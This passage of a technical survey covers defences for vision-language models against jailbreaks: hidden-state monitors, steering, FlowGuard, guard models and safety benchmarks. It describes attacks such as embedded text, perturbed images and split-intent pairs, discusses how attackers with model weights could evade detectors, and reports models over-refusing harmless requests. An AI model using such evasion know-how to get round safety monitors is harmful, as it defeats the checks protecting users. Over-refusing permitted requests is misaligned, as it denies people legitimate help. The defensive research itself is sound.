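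With harmful text, the search found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, on average less than 0.01% of the total. With harmful images and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, it found zero to nine. Silencing the text neurons lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and the rate for harmful images with the neutral instruction by 20 points. Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect on either rate. Refusals of harmful images thus seem to depend partly on the neurons that handle harmful text.

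The models' refusal rates are consistent with this. With the neutral instruction, InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of images that contained harmful writing but only 57.8% of harmful pictures. A model that reads embedded text well can also refuse it. Earlier work found that a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 far less safe, but in the study's ten newer models, adding one to a direct harmful request changed the refusal rate by at most ten points, and sometimes raised it.

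Silencing a neuron may remove only a stock phrase such as "I cannot", rather than the decision to refuse, and Li and colleagues found that this was largely what happened in some models. In Qwen2.5-VL, a single visual direction accounts for most of the effect on refusals, which weakens their claim that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions in the hidden states, compared with about five for text. Removing one visual direction cut refusals by 30 points, and removing 50 cut them by 53. Removing random directions also cut refusals, by 5 points for one direction and 25 for 50. Subtracting these leaves an effect of 25 points for one visual direction and 28 for 50. For text, removing even 100 directions cut refusals by only 7 points. A defence that reads one direction may therefore work better for images than the paper's conclusion suggests.

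In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) studied where a model combines an image and a text that are each harmless on their own. They built 57 pairs of requests that share an image but differ in one word of the question, such as "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?" Another 60 pairs share a question, such as "Can I swim here now?", but differ in the image. In each pair, one combination is safe and the other is not. Three models had to answer "Yes" for safe or "No" for unsafe.

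The researchers copied a hidden state from the safe run into the unsafe run at one layer, let the remaining layers finish, and measured how far the answer moved:

recovery = (P_copied − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

Each P is the probability of "Yes". A recovery of 0 means copying the state had no effect, and 1 means the unsafe run now gives the safe run's answer. In early layers, copying the states for the changed word or image region worked well, and copying the state at the last position of the input did almost nothing. In later layers this reversed, often abruptly. For image pairs in the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B, recovery at the last position rose from 0.39 to 0.90 in one layer, a little past the middle of the model. A monitor that reads the last position at too early a layer would therefore miss the model's answer.

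They also tested how well the last hidden state predicts the model's own verdict and the correct answer, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For image pairs, the AUROC was 0.94 or more for the model's own verdict once the last position had become effective, but only 0.75 to 0.82 for the correct answer. The models were often wrong, judging both halves correctly in only 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 image pairs.

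This limits what a monitor can do about split-intent requests. If a model classifies the rooftop photograph and the remark about falling as harmless, a monitor that reads that classification will probably let them through. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues leave open whether a correct classification exists elsewhere in the model. They also told the models to act as safety classifiers, and a model that is only answering a question may never compute such a classification.

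### Measuring along one direction

NEARSIDE, a detector for perturbation attacks, reduces the check to a single vector. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, took pairs of requests with the same text, one with an ordinary photograph and one with an optimised image. They recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last input token, E, and averaged the differences to get the "attacking direction":

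D = average of (E_attacked − E_ordinary)

For a new request, NEARSIDE calculates how far its hidden state extends along D and flags the request if

E · D / ‖D‖ > t

The threshold t is the average of this projection over all the training examples, midway between the averages for attacked and ordinary images. The check needs only one pass through the model, without generating a reply. On LLaVA it took 0.14 seconds, about one-fortieth of the time taken by the best earlier method in the comparison.

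NEARSIDE classified 83.1% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. Half the inputs were attacks, so guessing would score 50%. If its errors on LLaVA were split evenly between attacks and ordinary requests, it would flag about 17% of ordinary requests as attacks. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the optimised image produced a harmful reply and the photograph a harmless one, so the direction could reflect the harmful reply the model was about to give as well as the perturbation. The training data contained no embedded-text or split-intent attacks, so the accuracy figures don't apply to them.

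Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for signs of a refusal instead of signs of an attack. They collected words that models use when refusing, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and made a vector r with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. A model normally turns only its final hidden state into a score for each token. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion, W, to the hidden state h at every layer l and calculates the cosine similarity:

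F_l = cos(h_l W, r) = (h_l W · r) / (‖h_l W‖ ‖r‖)

Suppose the vocabulary is "sure", "sorry" and "cannot", so r = (0, 1, 1). A layer with scores (3, 1, 0) has an F of 0.22, and one with scores (1, 3, 2) has an F of 0.94. HiddenDetect adds up F over the range of layers that best separates a few safe and unsafe examples, and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. It needs no training beyond choosing the words, the layers and the threshold.

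Direct harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal through most of the model's layers. Jailbreaks produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, especially when they included generated images, and attacks succeeded more often the later the signal peaked. HiddenDetect may catch a jailbreak because it counts a refusal signal in the middle layers even if the signal fades before the model produces its first word.

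Jiang and colleagues report that HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports much lower figures for it, 0.827 on the same benchmark and 0.577 on FigStep's embedded text. AUROC also depends on the harmless requests used for comparison, which may explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on an attack called MML, which disguises the request rather than adding noise. It scored 0.913 for the open model CogVLM, but 0.453 for LLaVA and 0.337 for Qwen2.5-VL. A figure below 0.5 means that the attacks usually show less sign of refusal than the harmless requests do. HiddenDetect can't detect an attack if the disguise keeps refusal words from becoming more probable at any layer.

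### Telling unusual requests from harmful ones

A detector trained only on harmless requests needs no examples of attacks and can in principle catch new ones, but it may also flag harmless requests that are unfamiliar. The paper on representational contrastive scoring tested this with JailDAM, one such detector. On the original test data, 95% of the inputs that JailDAM flagged were attacks. That share fell to 57% when the test data also contained harmless inputs from other fields, including questions about medical images.

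Their solution was to train on both kinds of request and compare distances. They take the hidden state at the last input token from a middle layer, and a small network reduces it to 256 numbers, z. One of their two detectors, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), then calculates

s = ‖z − b₅₀‖ − ‖z − m₅₀‖

where b₅₀ is the 50th-nearest harmless example and m₅₀ the 50th-nearest malicious one. A high score means that the request is closer to the malicious examples. Suppose a question about an X-ray is 0.9 from the harmless examples and 1.2 from the malicious ones. A detector that used only the first distance might flag it as an outlier, but its contrastive score is −0.3, so KCD would probably pass it. The other detector, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD), replaces these distances with ones that allow for the shape and spread of each group of examples.

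The researchers trained on two families of attack from one collection and tested on a third family. With LLaVA, KCD caught 94.1% of attacks and flagged 10.1% of harmless requests, while HiddenDetect caught 79.9% and flagged 16.8%. MCD had the highest AUROC, 0.986. With Qwen2.5-VL, the new detectors flagged between 18% and 25% of harmless requests. Even 10.1% is a high rate for ordinary use, where attacks are rare. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

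The contrast also weakens the main advantage of training without attacks. KCD and MCD both failed on a set of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, until examples of them were added to the training data. Five to ten examples were enough for a large improvement, so a developer could adapt the detectors quickly, but only after discovering the new attack. The check adds only about 4% to 5.5% to the time of one pass through LLaVA.

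Liang and colleagues tried to avoid training on attacks in a different way. Their classifiers turn a request into a short list of numbers, one estimate of danger per layer. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild these lists using only safe requests. It rebuilds a familiar pattern accurately and an unfamiliar one badly, so the detector flags a request if

‖Ŝ − S‖² > τ

where S is the list, Ŝ the rebuilt version and τ the threshold. On five attacks that the detector had never encountered, and three models, every AUROC was at least 0.9997.

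Scores this close to perfect should be checked with harder tests. The safe training requests all came from GQA, with generated images replacing the original photographs, and JailDAM also scored very well until its testers varied the harmless data. The new detector may handle such variation better because its list contains estimates of danger rather than a general description of the content, so an unfamiliar X-ray could still produce a normal list. But the estimates come from classifiers trained on 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, which is a narrow basis for judging medical or legal material.

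### Steering the model towards refusal

Blocking a request is the simplest response to an alarm. Steering changes the hidden state instead and lets the model continue:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v points from one kind of behaviour to another, and α sets the strength. One way to find v is to average the differences between the hidden states for safe and unsafe examples. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this and added the vector to the hidden state at the last input position of an unsafe request. In later layers, this moved the model's verdict towards "safe" about as well as copying in the hidden state from the matching safe request. Subtracting the vector for a safe request moved the verdict towards "unsafe". Both changes had little effect in early layers, so the choice of layer matters for a steering defence. Sometimes the vector pushed the verdict further than intended.

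That experiment used only pairs that the models already judged correctly. It shows that a vector can change a verdict, but it is not evidence that steering would correct a mistaken one. Pushing every request towards refusal would catch some of the mistakes, but the models would also refuse more harmless requests.

*InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the vector from a second, safety-trained model and uses it to change the target model's hidden states when the request is harmful. The method is meant for language models that lose some of their safety when fine-tuned for a special purpose. Visual training does similar damage, as Zong and colleagues found with LLaVA, so the original language model might supply the vector for its multi-modal version. The two models need hidden states of the same length, and a given direction has to mean roughly the same thing in both. This is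 plausible for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but much less so for unrelated models.

ASTRA, the method in *Steering Away from Harm* (2024), works in the opposite direction. It finds vectors that represent harmful responses by estimating which parts of an adversarial image contribute to them, and then removes these directions while the model runs. The correction adapts to the request. A simple formula shows why this helps. If v has length 1, then

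h′ = h − (h · v) v

removes whatever part of h lies along v. With v = (0, 1), a state of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), while a state of (3, 0.1) barely changes. A request with little of the harmful direction in it keeps nearly the same hidden state, whereas a fixed vector would shift every request by the same amount.

*SafePTR* (2025) intervenes on tokens rather than directions. It prunes tokens to disrupt the attack, then restores information so that the model can still give a useful answer. This suits an attack concentrated in a few patches of an image. It is less suited to a split-intent request, where no single token is harmful and the model needs the patches that show the rooftop to recognise the danger.

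### FlowGuard: comparing text, image and both

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces FlowGuard. Before the model writes anything, FlowGuard takes the model's output probabilities for the first word of the reply and uses them to test how the model combines the two inputs. FlowGuard is included in this section because of that test, although it doesn't read hidden states.

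FlowGuard runs the model three times. P_t is the distribution over the first token with the user's text alone. P_v is the distribution with the image and a neutral prompt, "Describe this image". P_m is the distribution with the image and the user's text together. From these it calculates four features:

U_v = D_KL(P_m ‖ P_t)

U_t = D_KL(P_m ‖ P_v)

R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v)

S = [H(P_t) + H(P_v)] / 2 − H(P_m)

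D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which JailGuard uses to compare replies. Here, its logarithms are to base 2. U_v measures how much the image changes the prediction made from text, and U_t measures how much the text changes the prediction made from the image. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1, so R is high when the text and the image lead to similar predictions. H is the entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which measures uncertainty in bits. S is positive if combining the inputs makes the model more certain and negative if it makes the model less certain.

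The table shows worked examples for three invented requests, using a three-word vocabulary. Each distribution gives the probabilities of "The", "Sure" and "Sorry", in per cent.

| Request | Text alone | Image alone | Both | U_v | U_t | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about a photograph | 50, 25, 25 | 70, 15, 15 | 80, 10, 10 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Attack divided between text and image | 80, 10, 10 | 70, 20, 10 | 20, 50, 30 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.99 | −0.45 |
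| Harmful request with text and image in agreement | 10, 80, 10 | 15, 70, 15 | 5, 90, 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

In the divided attack, the text alone leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty and the image alone leaves 1.16, an average of 1.04. The text and image together leave 1.49 bits, so S is −0.45. The model also starts its response with "Sure" far more often than would be expected from either input alone, which makes U_v and U_t large.

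FlowGuard learns the normal range of the four features from 10,000 ordinary questions about images. Its isolation forest classifier splits the data repeatedly at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each request from the rest. A request with an unusual combination of features takes fewer splits to separate and gets a higher anomaly score. FlowGuard blocks requests that score above 0.5. It has to learn the normal range separately for each model, but doesn't require examples of attacks.

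Yeon and colleagues report that FlowGuard cut ASRs from over 90% to under 15% on unseen attacks, while reducing usefulness by less than 3%. Both figures hold for LLaVA, though only two of the attacks started above 90%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points across ordinary picture questions, blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people, and harmless requests that sound sensitive. The table below gives the ASRs on LLaVA, in per cent, for harmful requests from VLSU, the benchmark that contains the rooftop example. Llama Guard 4 is a guard model from Meta.

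| Attack | No defence | ECSO | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36.8 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Embedded text (FigStep) | 85.3 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 7.8 |
| Perturbed image | 50.5 | 8.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Perturbed image with optimised text | 93.8 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 8.4 |
| Perturbed image with generic text | 84.2 | 16.9 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Forbidden words coded in colours | 92.5 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

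FlowGuard has the lowest rate in every row, but it does less well against attacks in the text. On MM-SafetyBench, placing a long series of fake conversations before the request succeeded 14.2% of the time against FlowGuard and 8.5% against Llama Guard 4. FlowGuard added about 1.3 seconds per request and Llama Guard 4 about 2.3. CIDER added 8.5 seconds in the same test, although its designers had measured about one, so the comparison depends heavily on the set-up.

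### Split intent and agreement between channels

The last three attacks in the table split their content between image and text, but they also use optimised noise or a code. A plain split-intent request, like the photograph of the rooftop with the remark about falling, uses neither. The closest evidence for such requests is the row with no added attack, where the ASR fell from 36.8% to 3.1%. That row doesn't separate pairs in which both parts are harmless from pairs in which one is already suspicious, so the ASR for plain split intent could be higher than 3.1%.

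Even a low ASR would not be enough, because FlowGuard also has to let the rooftop photograph through when the user asks about the view. Yeon and colleagues list safe VLSU pairs among their tests for false alarms but report results only for the other three benign sets. Without results on the safe pairs, we can't tell whether FlowGuard recognises dangerous combinations or just tends to flag pairs of this kind.

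There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, that FlowGuard may partly be reacting to requests unlike the short questions it learned from. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones best when there was no added attack, with an AUROC of about 0.97. Yet its theory is that an attack disturbs how the model combines text and image, and a plain harmful request need not disturb anything. Its small loss on harmless requests that sound sensitive counts against a simple version of the second explanation. Tests with safe requests for long essays or document translations would help to settle the question.

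The third invented request shows the theoretical gap. The text and image each make "Sure" likely, and together they make it more likely still. The request is harmful, but its features are close to those of the ordinary question. FlowGuard measures whether the predictions fit together, not whether the answer is safe. In FlowGuard's own tests, R alone had an AUROC of about 0.32 on VLSU, so the text and image agreed more in the harmful requests than in the harmless ones.

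Yeon and colleagues tested an attack designed to produce this agreement. They optimised a text suffix and an image separately, each to make the model begin "Sure, here is", and then combined them. The ASR on LLaVA was 86.4% without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. The average S was −0.31, compared with +0.42 for matching benign inputs, because the model predicted the same top word from both inputs but assigned different probabilities to the rest of the vocabulary. This is good evidence that FlowGuard works against one way of forcing agreement, but weaker evidence that it works against a harmful request in which a natural image and plain text already agree.

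### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker with the model's weights can try to produce a harmful reply and normal features at the same time. Yeon and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the attack:

minimise L_jailbreak + λ ‖φ − μ‖

Here φ is the list of four features, μ is its average for benign requests, and λ is the weight on avoiding detection. The table gives the ASR before FlowGuard blocks anything.

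| λ | ASR | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 |

Only the last setting gets below the blocking threshold of 0.5, and few of its attacks work. The researchers conclude that an attack can't both succeed and avoid detection. However, they tested no settings between 1 and 10, where the score crosses the threshold and the ASR could be anywhere between 6.8% and 42.1%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. The penalty also pulls the features towards the benign average, while FlowGuard accepts a region around it. An attack that aimed for the edge of that region might succeed more often.

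FlowGuard's random splits at least make its final score hard to optimise directly. NEARSIDE's projection and HiddenDetect's cosine are smooth functions of the hidden state, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects them and use that to search for an attack that also evades detection. An attacker could also try to evade a detector that acts before the reply begins by delaying the harmful content. When FlowGuard checked the first three tokens instead of one, it caught 2.1% of the attacks that had escaped the single-token check, but took three times as long.

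Keeping the weights secret makes these attacks harder, but it also prevents customers from using most of the defences in this category, which read or change hidden states. FlowGuard is an exception because it compares next-token probabilities, so it can work through an interface that reveals only the most likely ones, though not through one that returns only text. When it had only the top 20 token probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini, the average ASR over nine attacks was 10.4%, compared with about 9% for LLaVA with the full distribution. The attack that uses a long series of fake conversations succeeded 15.5% of the time, just above the 15% in the headline claim.

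## From 2025: judging image and text together

Yeon and colleagues' FlowGuard compares a model's predictions from each channel with its prediction from both, but doesn't judge what the image and text mean together. In 2025, researchers at Apple built VLSU, the benchmark that contains the rooftop photograph, to measure how well models make that judgement. They presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Models did far worse when the image and text were harmful only in combination. In the same period, several teams trained guard models to read image and text together.

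### Three labels for every pair

Palaskar and colleagues label the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Unsafe content promotes, encourages or expresses something harmful, and a model should refuse to engage with it. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without that aim, often to teach or inform, and a model should answer it carefully but helpfully. For example, a picture from a chemistry textbook might come with the question "what could we create with these mixtures?" If the question were about making poison, the pair would be unsafe.

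Three labels with three possible values allow 27 patterns. Only 17 occur, partly because unsafe text makes the pair unsafe whatever the picture shows. The benchmark has 8,187 pairs, of which 2,186 are safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe. Every pair has its own real photograph. A language model wrote most of the texts. Trained graders, usually three, labelled each text and each pair, and one of the researchers labelled the images.

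### When only the combination is harmful

Palaskar and colleagues asked models to sort the pairs into the three classes. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. It fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model, when the image and text were each safe alone but unsafe together. Random guessing would score 33%.

Ambiguous labels don't explain the drop, because any two human graders agreed on 82.5% of these safe-safe-unsafe pairs, compared with only 54.1% of unsafe pairs that combined a borderline image with a borderline text. A bigger concern is the small sample, since the grading records suggest that the benchmark has only about 40 safe-safe-unsafe pairs. An accuracy of 40% therefore has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, but the gap to 90% is still much too large to be chance.

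The size of the drop also depends on the task. MSTS, the earlier suite of 400 prompts, consists entirely of pairs that are unsafe only in combination, and GPT-4o classified 93.3% of them correctly when choosing between safe and unsafe. In the three-way task, calling an unsafe pair borderline counts as an error, even though the model recognised the dangerous subject. The range of 20% to 55% is therefore not a general rate at which models miss split intent.

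In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when it received them separately. A better image encoder would not fix these errors, because the model failed when combining the image and text.

To compare VLSU with older benchmarks, Palaskar and colleagues counted borderline pairs as safe and scored models by F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the model flags. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 of the models, 74.6, compared with 91 for people. Both had an accuracy of 81.6%. These figures imply that each model caught about 82% of the unsafe pairs and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones. The human score is slightly inflated, because the researchers compared each grader's label with a majority vote that included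 it. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Models had scored much higher on the older benchmarks. The best F1 was 99.8 on MSTS, from the open model GLM-4.1V, and 97.8 on MM-SafetyBench. But those sets contain only unsafe prompts, so a model can get a perfect score by flagging everything. On VLSU, GLM-4.1V got an F1 of 51.9, while flagging everything would score 49.4. Its accuracy of 40.8% implies that it flagged about 87% of the acceptable pairs.

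Telling models to describe the image, summarise the text and then assess the two together helped only the weaker ones. On the three-way task, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 42.3 to 51.4. F1 changed by a point or less for Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

### Caution and helpfulness

Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusals, because classifying a pair is different from answering it. They gave two models the same requests under two instructions, one stressing harmlessness and the other helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

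| Model | Instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

The helpful instruction nearly ended Gemini's over-blocking of borderline requests, but Gemini then answered almost half of the unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that instructions change how readily a model refuses without making it better at telling the requests apart. This slightly understates Gemini's improvement, since the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and borderline requests was 28 points under the first instruction and 44 under the second. With the helpful instruction, Qwen refused more of the safe and borderline requests and fewer of the unsafe ones, so an instruction's effect on one model is a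 poor guide to its effect on another.

### Answering from one channel

A model can look safe on image-text pairs while ignoring half of each pair. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, call this a unimodal shortcut. If V is the image, T the text and R the reply, the model takes a shortcut when

P(R | V, T) ≈ P(R | T)  or  P(R | V, T) ≈ P(R | V)

so that one of the inputs makes almost no difference to the reply. A model that refuses whenever it meets an alarming word behaves like this, and it will pass any test in which alarming words always mean danger.

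CSR-Bench contains 7,405 image-text pairs designed so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In 1,087 of them, the image and text each look harmless but are harmful together. In another 296, the text sounds dangerous but the image shows that it is not, as when someone asks about violence in a video game. A further 378 contain requests for judgements about people that their appearance can't support, such as whether someone is suitable for a job. The rest test whether misleading text can override what the image shows. In one example, the model has to say whether two objects of different colours have the same shape, and the text falsely states that a change of colour usually means a change of shape.

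For the first three groups, there is also a control. Gemini merged each picture and question into a single sentence with the same meaning, and the benchmark compares the scores:

Δ = S(image and text) − S(merged sentence)

If a model handles 60% of the pairs correctly and 75% of the merged sentences, Δ is −15 points. Liu, Shi and colleagues tested 16 models and found that most did worse on the pairs than on the sentences, and that the models tended to follow the text when it conflicted with the picture. Larger models of the same family did only slightly better. The models' scores on the sentences were also mediocre, so images are only part of the problem.

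The control can't identify why a model did worse on the picture and question than on the sentence Gemini made by merging them. Gemini had already combined the two, so the model may have failed to combine them itself, or it may have missed a detail in the picture. Models that did better on the safety and bias pairs often refused more of the harmless pairs, which is clearer evidence of shortcuts. Refusing at the first sign of trouble would produce this pattern, whereas a better understanding of the pairs should have improved results on both kinds.

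### A guard before or after the model

A company can leave this judgement to a guard model instead of the assistant itself. A guard placed before the assistant receives the image I and the request q, and can block them before the assistant runs, but it can't take the assistant's reply into account. A guard placed after the assistant can also receive the reply a. It can then allow a suspicious request that the assistant answered safely, but the user has to wait for the check.

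For the rooftop photograph, a guard placed before the assistant has to recognise the danger from the photograph and the remark. A guard placed after the assistant also receives the cheerful reply about trying new things, but the reply helps only if the guard has the photograph and the remark too. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a guard that also reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

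A guard can be less accurate when it judges a reply along with the request. In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for split-intent content that classified 91.2% of requests correctly, but only 74.8% of requests with replies. They suggest that judging a whole exchange takes more reasoning because the guard has to relate the reply to both the question and the image.

### What the guards read and how developers train them

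Guard models differ in what they can read, and this decides which attacks they have any chance of catching.

| Guard | What it reads | Training |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | An image and a written safety policy | About 5,500 examples labelled by people, in nine categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text, or text with images | A smaller version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned to classify content |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text, an image or both, with or without a reply | 123,000 examples with written reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
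| SafeAtlas Guard | An image, an image with a request, or both with a reply | 1.5 million examples on a five-level scale |

The details of LlavaGuard 1.2 come from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), and those of Llama Guard 4 from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). LlavaGuard's policy defines what counts as unsafe, and an operator can change it without retraining the model. But LlavaGuard isn't designed to take the user's question as input, so it can't be expected to recognise split intent.

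GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, had GPT-4o write the reasoning for the training examples and fine-tuned the guard to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning on examples that the guard had got wrong in all four attempts. The guard labels both the request and the reply, and its reward is

r = (c − 1) / min(l, β)²

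where c is 1 if both labels are right, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is, l is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. With one label wrong, the reward is −8 at a length of 0.25 and −2 at a length of 0.5, provided the cap is no lower than that. With both right, it is zero at any length. The guard therefore gains from reasoning for longer only when it might otherwise make a mistake.

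To make the training harder, Liu, Zhai and colleagues also merged the images and texts of pairs of examples. They labelled the result harmful if either original was harmful, and harmless otherwise. This trains the guard to find one harmful item among harmless ones, but not to detect split intent, where two harmless items are harmful in combination.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, published in August, wanted a guard that could express degrees of risk. They had three existing guards label each request and reply, and used the disagreements to place it on a scale from 1 (all say safe) to 5 (all say unsafe). The resulting guard estimates a probability p(k) for each level k and converts these into a score from 0 to 100:

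s = 100 × (μ − 1) / 4,  where μ = Σₖ k · p(k)

For example, probabilities of 0, 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent for levels 1 to 5 give a μ of 3.7 and a score of 67.5. An operator can choose the score at which to block a request.

The three guards that supplied the labels were Llama Guard 4, GuardReasoner-VL and Qwen3Guard, which reads only text. If all three miss the danger in a split-intent request, the request is labelled safe in the training data, and the new guard learns the same mistake. It may not learn every mistake in the labels, however, since it agreed with people more often than the labels did. On 600 items that people rated from 1 to 5, the trained guard matched their rating exactly on 59.8%, compared with 52.5% for the original labels.

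### How the guards score

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the guards on the same 11 tests. The table gives the average F1 for unsafe content.

| Guard | Images and requests | Replies about images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 67.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 78.0 | 62.8 | 80.6 |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 80.6 | 77.7 | 83.7 |

SafeAtlas Guard had an advantage because its developers could set its blocking threshold separately for each test. Its 2.6-point lead over GuardReasoner-VL in the first column is small enough for this to matter, but its much larger lead on replies is more convincing. The amount of training data seems to matter less than one might expect. *ProGuard* (2025) used 87,000 examples, balanced between text, images and pairs, and its 7-billion-parameter guard scored 75.0 on images and requests and 72.1 on replies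 in the same comparison.

A guard that accepts images can still be much better at judging text. Llama Guard 4's weakness on images also appears in other tests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4's F1 was well below 70 on most sets of images without text, and *PGuard* (2026) gives it an average of 47.4 on requests, compared with 74.1 for PGuard itself.

None of these averages measures split intent separately, and neither does Llama Guard 4's result on VLSU in FlowGuard's tests. Better evidence comes from two guards trained for split intent.

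Cui and colleagues collected 2,100 image-text combinations in which the image and the text are each harmless on their own, and sorted them by how the harm arises. Sometimes the image supplies the setting, as when someone asks for jokes to tell and the photograph shows people in mourning. Sometimes the harm depends on cultural knowledge, such as knowing that chrysanthemums are a bad wedding gift in some cultures because they signify mourning. Most models did best when the image supplied the setting, and had more trouble with metaphors and cultural knowledge.

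ShieldVLM is Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned on about 4,200 examples, half of them safe, with reasoning that covers the image and text separately and then together. The test had 210 split-intent requests and 210 safe ones. ShieldVLM caught 176 of the split-intent requests, with 3 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's earlier guard for images, caught 9, with no false alarms.

Some of that success may come from a shortcut. When Cui and colleagues trained the guard to give labels without reasoning, its average accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.2% on split-intent content, but from 89.2% to 83.7% on openly harmful content from other datasets. They suspect that this version had learned superficial patterns in the split-intent data. This is plausible because the safe and unsafe training examples came from different datasets, so a guard could learn to tell the datasets apart.

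Zhang, Li and Lu (2025) tested their guard, *CrossGuard*, on the 167 split-intent pairs in SIUO, which they had not used in training. It let through 5.4% of them, compared with 60.3% when they left generated split-intent examples out of the training data. LlavaGuard let through 90.8%. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, the paper gives both 50.4% and 89.8%. Training on split-intent examples clearly helps, and CrossGuard achieved its result with LLaVA-1.5, a weak model by current standards.

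SIUO has no safe pairs, though. Zhang, Li and Lu measured false alarms on MMBench, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, and CrossGuard allowed most of them. A harmless question about the view from a rooftop is harder to judge, because the photograph is the same as in the dangerous request. Without a test on such pairs, CrossGuard's low rate on SIUO could partly reflect a tendency to block any pair that resembles a dangerous one.

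### Who did the refusing

A guard's published score can include work that the guard didn't do. If a company puts a guard in front of an assistant and 90 of 100 harmful requests end in refusals, some of those refusals may come from the assistant's own safety training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, an August study, separated the two. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never runs the assistant, so it is easy to count the guard's blocks apart from the assistant's refusals. The guard's share is

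share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + assistant's refusals)

WildGuard, a text-only guard, was tested in front of two open models with 100 harmful requests in each condition. Two of the conditions disguised the requests, for instance as a programming exercise.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Assistant's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request written in the image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
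| The request in disguise | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can occur only in testing, because a real attacker doesn't send the plain request along with the disguised one. Benchmarks often store both versions side by side, and an evaluator's software may pass the wrong one to the guard. The same mistake can make other defences look more effective than they are. ECSO, which has a model check its own reply and answer again without the image, appeared to cut one model's ASR by 63 points when it received the plain request, but by 3 points when it received the disguised one.

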